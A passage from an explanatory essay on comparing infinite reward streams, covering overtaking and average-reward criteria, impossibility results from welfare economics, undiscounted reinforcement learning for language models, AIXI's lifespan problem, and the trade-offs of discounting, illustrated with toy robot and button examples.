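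Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, reached a similar conclusion using probability. He let rewards take any value between 0 and 1, and required only that one stream rank above another if its reward is higher at every date. If we draw the rewards of two streams at random, the event that the second is at least as good as the first has no well-defined probability under any complete ranking that meets this requirement and treats dates equally. Events of this kind also can't be constructed explicitly.

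Zame also stated a theorem implying that, under any ranking that treats dates equally, almost no randomly drawn pair is strictly ranked. Greinecker and Nielsen, in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?: Correction*, give a counterexample but find that the error doesn't affect Zame's other results. The conclusion does hold for the overtaking criterion. If all the rewards are independent draws from the same range, the lead is a random walk that keeps changing sign forever, so the pair is unranked with probability 1.

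Later work shows that this problem is hard to avoid by weakening the first axiom. In *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) show that the ranking still implies the existence of a non-Ramsey set even if it may ignore improvements unless they occur at a share of dates that doesn't shrink to zero. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) extends the result to another condition on improvements. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) shows that the existence of non-Ramsey sets doesn't guarantee a complete ranking, which requires strictly more of the axiom of choice.

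Complete rankings exist if we accept that axiom. Lauwers describes one that uses an ultrafilter, the device behind Cai and Nitta's hyperreal numbers. It ranks u at least as high as v if the ultrafilter contains the set of steps at which u's running total is at least as large as v's. Every ultrafilter contains either the set of odd numbers or the set of even numbers, but not both. If it contains the odd numbers, the robot does its job first for every c between 0 and 2, and if it contains the even numbers, the robot runs the errand first. So this ranking is complete only because someone has chosen in advance, for no reason, whether odd or even steps count.

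It also violates stationarity. Suppose the ultrafilter contains the odd numbers, so that job first ranks above errand first. Adding the same reward to the start of both streams shifts the steps where job first leads from odd to even, so errand first then ranks higher.

### Ranking what the planner can produce

A planner seldom needs to compare all possible streams. The stationary policies of a finite MDP produce only streams that approach a repeating cycle, and average overtaking ranks every pair of these streams by an explicit formula. Lauwers's and Zame's results don't apply to this restricted set.

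A planner that can choose to earn either 0 or 1 at each step can produce every stream of 0s and 1s, yet the first axiom alone implies that its best plan is to earn 1 every time. The impossibility results mean that no explicit formula can rank all the other plans against one another, but the planner doesn't need one, because only the optimal plan has to be comparable with every other plan. Similarly, some pairs of time-varying policies in a finite MDP are unranked, but there is still a stationary policy that is at least as good as all of them under average overtaking.

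Incompleteness matters when the only available plans are irregular. Suppose a planner must commit either to a steady reward of 1 or to the earlier stream, which alternates between 2 and 0 in blocks that double in length. The second stream's cumulative lead over the first, averaged over all steps so far, is about 1.6 at step 31 and −2 at step 63. The swings in this average keep growing, so average overtaking doesn't rank the two streams. A planner can't be forced into this choice in a finite MDP, because the environment would have to keep track of ever longer blocks, but it can be in a model with infinitely many states.

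The designer can add a ranking for this pair without contradicting any theorem. The impossibility results apply only to an explicit rule that would rank every such pair in advance. A designer whose model has infinitely many states should therefore check which irregular streams the planner could have to choose between.

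## Undiscounted objectives in AI research

A version of the overtaking comparison already appears in reinforcement learning theory. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. That sum may be infinite, so anyone testing the hypothesis must first decide what maximising the sum means.

### An eventual comparison of totals

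In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step N onward, its expected running total of reward is never smaller than the other's. The discount factor can vary with the agent's latest observation and action, and if it is always 1, the totals are undiscounted.

This is the form of catching up that takes no limit. It can disagree with the lower-limit definition only when the lower or upper limit of the lead is exactly zero:

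| Lead of u over v | Lower-limit definition | Eventual comparison |
|---|---|---|
| −½, −¼, −⅛, … | tie | v is better |
| 1, −½, ¼, −⅛, … | tie | no ranking |
| 1, −½, 1, −¼, 1, −⅛, … | u is better | no ranking |

In an appendix, Bowling and colleagues relate their rule to average reward. A policy with a higher long-run average eventually pulls ahead in total reward and stays ahead. If two policies have the same average, the one with the larger bias eventually does so, because the difference between their totals tends to the difference between their biases.

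However, the appendix defines bias as the ordinary limit of the running total minus T times the average. The robot with a battery has no such limit, because this quantity is 1, 0, 1, 0, … if it does its job first, so the result about biases doesn't apply. When the errand is worth between 0 and 2, the running total for doing the job first is alternately above and below the total for doing the errand first, so neither the eventual comparison nor overtaking ranks the two.

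### Complete preferences, unranked policies

Bowling and colleagues derive rewards from preferences over finite histories and lotteries between them. A finite history records what the agent observed and did up to some step. They assume the four standard axioms of expected utility theory. One of these, completeness, requires that for any two histories or lotteries, either one is preferred or the two are equally good.

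A fifth axiom concerns delay. Write t·h for the history h with one extra step t in front. Given the other four axioms, the fifth holds exactly when some utility function satisfies

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the extra step and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is its discount factor.

The axioms don't settle whether to discount, but a designer can use a coin toss to find out which discount factor γ fits their own preferences. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets a history worth 10 or one worth 2, and the designer must put an idle step worth nothing before one of them. With γ = 1, the choice makes no difference. With γ = 0.9, delaying the better history gives an expected utility of 5.5, and delaying the worse one gives 5.9.

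Completeness doesn't remove the gap in the robot's case. The designer prefers the history that job first has produced at every odd step and the one that errand first has produced at every even step, so the designer still has no preference between the two policies. An instruction to maximise reward may therefore fail to pick out a policy. This doesn't refute the reward hypothesis, because Bowling and colleagues apply the same eventual comparison to preferences and to rewards, which leaves the same pairs unranked in both. They describe their treatment of infinite sequences as one simple option among several.

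Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object to completeness for another reason. It excludes goals that involve incomparable values, and they suggest happiness and justice as a possible example. But the robot has only one value to pursue, and a designer who accepts completeness still faces the gap in the overtaking criterion's ranking.

### Why language-model training mostly avoids the problem

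Much recent work on training language models by reinforcement learning uses no discounting. In *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs*, Lee and Ryu (2025) study whether the usual training methods, called policy gradient methods, still converge in that case. These methods adjust the probabilities of actions in the direction that increases expected total reward.

Lee and Ryu assume that positive rewards and negative rewards each have a finite expected total, from every state and under every policy. The assumption holds when a model receives a single reward at the end of its answer. In the version that Ayoub and colleagues study, a checker awards 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the answer has a maximum length. The expected undiscounted total is the probability of a correct answer. This is finite for every policy, so the overtaking criterion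 ranks every pair of policies.

The assumption excludes most work that never ends. Lee and Ryu prove that it implies an expected reward of zero in any state that a policy is certain to keep revisiting. The robot violates the assumption because it earns 2 on every battery cycle. A language-model agent that earned a reward for each task in an endless queue would also violate it.

Even with finite totals, Lee and Ryu find two difficulties that discounting would prevent. One is that a small change in a policy can make its value jump. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0 for each step it stays where it is, and a single reward of −1 on the step when it leaves. Staying for ever is worth 0. But an agent that leaves with probability ε at each step will certainly leave eventually, so its policy is worth −1 however small ε is. If we discount with γ = 0.99, the value instead rises smoothly towards 0 as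 ε shrinks, from about −0.09 for ε = 0.001 to about −0.01 for ε = 0.0001.

The jump in value at the optimum matters because language models usually give every possible action a positive probability. Training can bring ε arbitrarily close to zero, but the undiscounted value stays at −1. Lee and Ryu show that the jump disappears if no reward is negative, as with a checker that awards 1 or 0. The running totals suggest that the jump matters little over short horizons. With ε equal to one in a million, the expected total reward over 10,000 steps is only about −0.01.

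The other difficulty is that a correct table of values may not identify the best policy. With the button that can be pressed only once, for a reward of 1, pressing and waiting both have an optimal value of 1, since the agent can still press later. An agent that chooses by an accurate table, such as one learned by Q-learning, may therefore wait forever. Policy gradient methods evaluate the policy the agent follows, so waiting forever has a value of 0.

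Randomness makes the agent certain to incur the penalty in one of these examples and certain to collect the reward in the other. Lee and Ryu consider only policies that give every action a positive probability. The states the agent can revisit for ever are the same under all such policies, and so are the states it eventually leaves for good. The expected number of visits to each state it leaves for good is finite, and Lee and Ryu use these numbers to derive a gradient formula and convergence guarantees without a discount factor.

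### Agents that never stop

Abel and colleagues want researchers to pay more attention to agents that keep adapting, rather than those that find a solution and stop learning. Recent theory for endless tasks mostly uses average reward. *Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (2026) analyses a policy gradient method directly for this objective, because intuitions from discounting can fail there. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports significant progress on such problems but lists many basic statistical questions as open.

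Some of these methods resemble the economists' comparison with the golden rule. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) describes R-learning, an early algorithm that subtracts the policy's average reward from each reward to keep the learned values bounded.

Hutter connects averaging with a much wider class of discounting. Take any positive weights γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ γ₃ ≥ … with a finite sum, and let V_k be the weighted average of all rewards from step k onward:

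V_k = (γ_k·u_k + γ_(k+1)·u_(k+1) + …) / (γ_k + γ_(k+1) + …).

Hutter proves that if rewards are bounded and both V_k and the average S_T/T converge as k and T grow, they converge to the same limit. The result holds even if the environment is not an MDP.

Either limit can fail to exist. The stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … has an average of ½, but with a constant discount factor of 0.9, V_k alternates between about 0.53 and 0.47. If the stream has one 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on, the average is still ½, but V_k swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 because the runs eventually become much longer than the agent's fixed planning horizon.

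Hutter therefore recommends weights that fall roughly as 1/k², such as 1/(k(k + 1)). At step k, half of the remaining weight falls on the next k steps, so the agent looks further ahead as time passes. With these weights, V_k has a limit exactly when the average does. The agent also keeps to its plans because, as Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, the weight of each reward depends only on its date, not on when the agent makes its decision.

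The theorem is of limited use for choosing a plan. It compares two measures of performance in the distant future, so a bonus of 1,000 at the start affects neither. Agents that use the two measures can also make different choices. If an agent with the weights 1/(k(k + 1)) reaches the fork with three corridors at step k, it values corridor B at 10k/(k + 5) and corridor C at 11k/(k + 6). It takes B if k is less than 5 and C if k is greater than 5. An agent that maximises its average always takes C.

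### The lifespan of AIXI

AIXI is Hutter's theoretical model of a universally intelligent agent. It assigns a probability to every computable environment, with simpler ones more likely, and chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward over a lifespan of m steps. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter describes the choice of lifespan as the model's only significant arbitrary element.

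In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter defines an immortal version of the agent, which seems to avoid the arbitrary choice of a lifespan. It takes an action that is optimal for arbitrarily long lifespans, and such an action always exists if there are finitely many actions. This rule is related to the limit plan and can fail in the same way.

Hutter's example is an agent that earns nothing while it works and 1 for each day of holiday. After n consecutive days of work, it may take n² days off. With a lifespan of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 off. With 10,100 days, it is to work for 100 days and take 10,000 off. As the lifespan grows, the holiday recedes, and the immortal agent works for ever and earns nothing. (Hutter's heading for this passage is "Immortal agents are lazy", though this one never takes a day off.)

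Good infinite plans exist, so the problem comes from taking the limit. For example, if the agent works for n days and then rests for n² days, with n = 1, 2, 3, …, its average reward tends to 1, the highest possible.

Hutter considers whether a very large finite lifespan, such as 2^(2^16) steps, would be enough. In the holiday problem, an agent with that lifespan would work for about 2^(2^15) days before its first day off. No machine will run that long, so in practice the agent would do no better than the immortal one. Hutter leaves open whether the choice of lifespan is a minor detail or a central problem for planning.

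Using average reward doesn't solve the problem either, because early mistakes don't affect the long-run average. Summing the differences between the agent's rewards and that average would account for them, but Hutter points out that in general environments this sum may never converge, and the robot's battery cycle is a simple example.

### What an unknown environment adds

So far the planner has known its environment, or at least its probabilities. An agent that has to learn them can lose reward in the process. In another of Hutter's examples, one of N possible outputs always earns 1 and the others earn 0. Whatever order the agent tries them in, in some environment the right one comes last, after N − 1 failures. These failures don't affect the long-run average reward, but under the overtaking criterion they matter, because the total reward of an agent that happens to start with the right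 output stays N − 1 higher forever. No learner can therefore be overtaking optimal in every possible environment. If the designer assigns probabilities to the environments and compares expected totals, the best plan is to try the most likely output first.

Some mistakes are permanent. Hutter gives the example of losing an arm, and also discusses an environment in which one wrong choice at the start deprives the agent of all later reward. He suggests counting this as one wrong decision, since the agent could not have known better. That is a fairer measure of how well the agent learns, but at every step its total reward still falls further behind that of an agent that chose correctly.

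An undiscounted agent can have no best plan when it is able to keep learning but can't undo its mistakes. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 per step for ever and the other to nothing, and the agent can't come back through either. It starts with a 50 per cent chance of choosing wrongly. Each step it spends inspecting the doors earns nothing but halves that chance. One more inspection gives up less than one unit of expected reward and permanently raises the expected reward per step. Every plan that eventually chooses a door is therefore overtaken by a plan that inspects once more. The limit of these plans is to inspect for ever, which earns nothing.

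If the agent knew which door was right, this would be a finite MDP with an obvious best plan. Because the agent is uncertain, the state must also include its current odds, which can take infinitely many values, so the existence results for finite MDPs no longer apply. Averaging the reward doesn't help, since another inspection raises the average too. A fixed horizon works well here, and the best plan is to inspect 8 times if the horizon is 1,000 steps and 18 times if it is a million. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best plan is to inspect 5 times.

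Hutter expected that a long enough horizon, or a general enough set of initial probabilities, would remove most problems of balancing exploration against reward. Laurent Orseau later showed that this was too optimistic for AIXI, which eventually stops exploring and so can't match an informed agent in every computable environment.

Designers who discount face a related problem, because they must choose the discount factor before they know the environment. In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested a planner that knew its environment and could either take a reward of 4 at almost any step or follow a longer route to a reward of 1,000. With discount factors of 0.4 or less, it took the small reward every time and collected 792 over 200 steps. With factors of 0.6 or more, it collected 33,000.

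The lowest discount factor that guarantees a Blackwell optimal policy is hard to calculate even when the designer knows the whole model. Dewanto and Gallagher found that it varied with the number of states and with the rewards, even among environments of the same type. In one grid-navigation task it was about 0.83. Lower factors gave worse policies, while higher factors slowed learning. Ayoub and colleagues note that a finite set of reasoning problems has one threshold that is safe for all of them, which is the highest of their individual thresholds. But a designer has to know the problems to find it, and a new problem may need a higher factor.

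### The case for keeping a discount factor

In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pitis derives a form of discounting from seven axioms of rational planning. The discount factor may depend on the state and action, and it may exceed 1 in places as long as the agent discounts in the long run. A single fixed factor is too restrictive. In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever beside a cliff with three parallel paths, and it can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back. Pitis assigns plausible utilities to the routes, including 100 for the low path, 0 for the middle and 50 for the high one, and no fixed factor below 1 can reproduce them all.

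"Horizon continuity" is the axiom that requires long-run discounting. Under this axiom, if an agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility must approach that of following the first policy for ever as n grows. An undiscounted planner violates the axiom when it has a button that can be pressed only once, for a reward of 1. Waiting n steps and then pressing the button is worth 1 for every n, but waiting for ever is worth 0.

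The axiom rules out endless postponement by assumption. I don't think it gives much independent reason to discount, since a designer who wants to treat all dates equally can reject it. Bowling and colleagues do without it and allow a discount factor of exactly 1. Pitis's result is still useful to a designer who accepts the axiom, because it shows that there is always a model with a fixed discount factor whose optimal values match the agent's true utilities, although the model may assign the wrong values to policies that are not optimal.

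The practical case for discounting is stronger. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the familiar reasons that totals stay finite and updates converge. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) explains that, with average reward, an update is not guaranteed to bring two different estimates closer together under any measure of distance, and the equations for a policy's values have more than one solution. Dewanto and Gallagher add that discounted methods don't require knowing whether the agent can get trapped in separate parts of the environment, and that discounting reduces the noise in gradient estimates.

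### The case for average reward

Dewanto and Gallagher prefer average reward for tasks in which the agent keeps revisiting every state under every policy. Average reward has no discount factor to tune, and the best average is the same from every starting state. It is also closer to what researchers usually report, an agent's undiscounted reward over test runs of a fixed length.

They also argue that in such tasks every policy with the highest average is Blackwell optimal, so a designer needs only the average. This isn't quite true. Suppose a robot with a full battery can do a heavy job worth 2, which empties the battery half the time, or a light job worth 1½, which empties it a quarter of the time. When the battery is empty, recharging earns nothing and succeeds half the time. Both policies average 1 per step and keep revisiting both states. The expected running totals from a full battery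 are 2, 3, 4, … for the heavy job and about 1.5, 2.63, 3.66, … for the light job. The heavy job's lead tends to ⅓, so the heavy job overtakes the light one. It is also better for every discount factor below 1.

The total loss here is a third of a unit over an infinite run. In a finite model, any stationary policy with the highest average reward falls behind the best one by a bounded amount, so Dewanto and Gallagher's practical advice still holds when that amount is small compared with the rewards involved.

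In tasks that end, the long-run average reward is zero under every policy, so Dewanto and Gallagher add a step that sends the agent back to the start and makes the task repeat forever. This changes the objective from reward per attempt to reward per step. In the earlier example, the reliable policy always succeeds, at step 3 or step 4, while the hasty one stops at step 2 and succeeds 90 per cent of the time. With one step for each restart, the reliable policy earns 1/4.5 ≈ 0.22 per step and the hasty one earns 0.9/3 = 0.3. The hasty policy is therefore the right choice for a machine that repeats a low-stakes task all day, but not when each attempt matters by itself.
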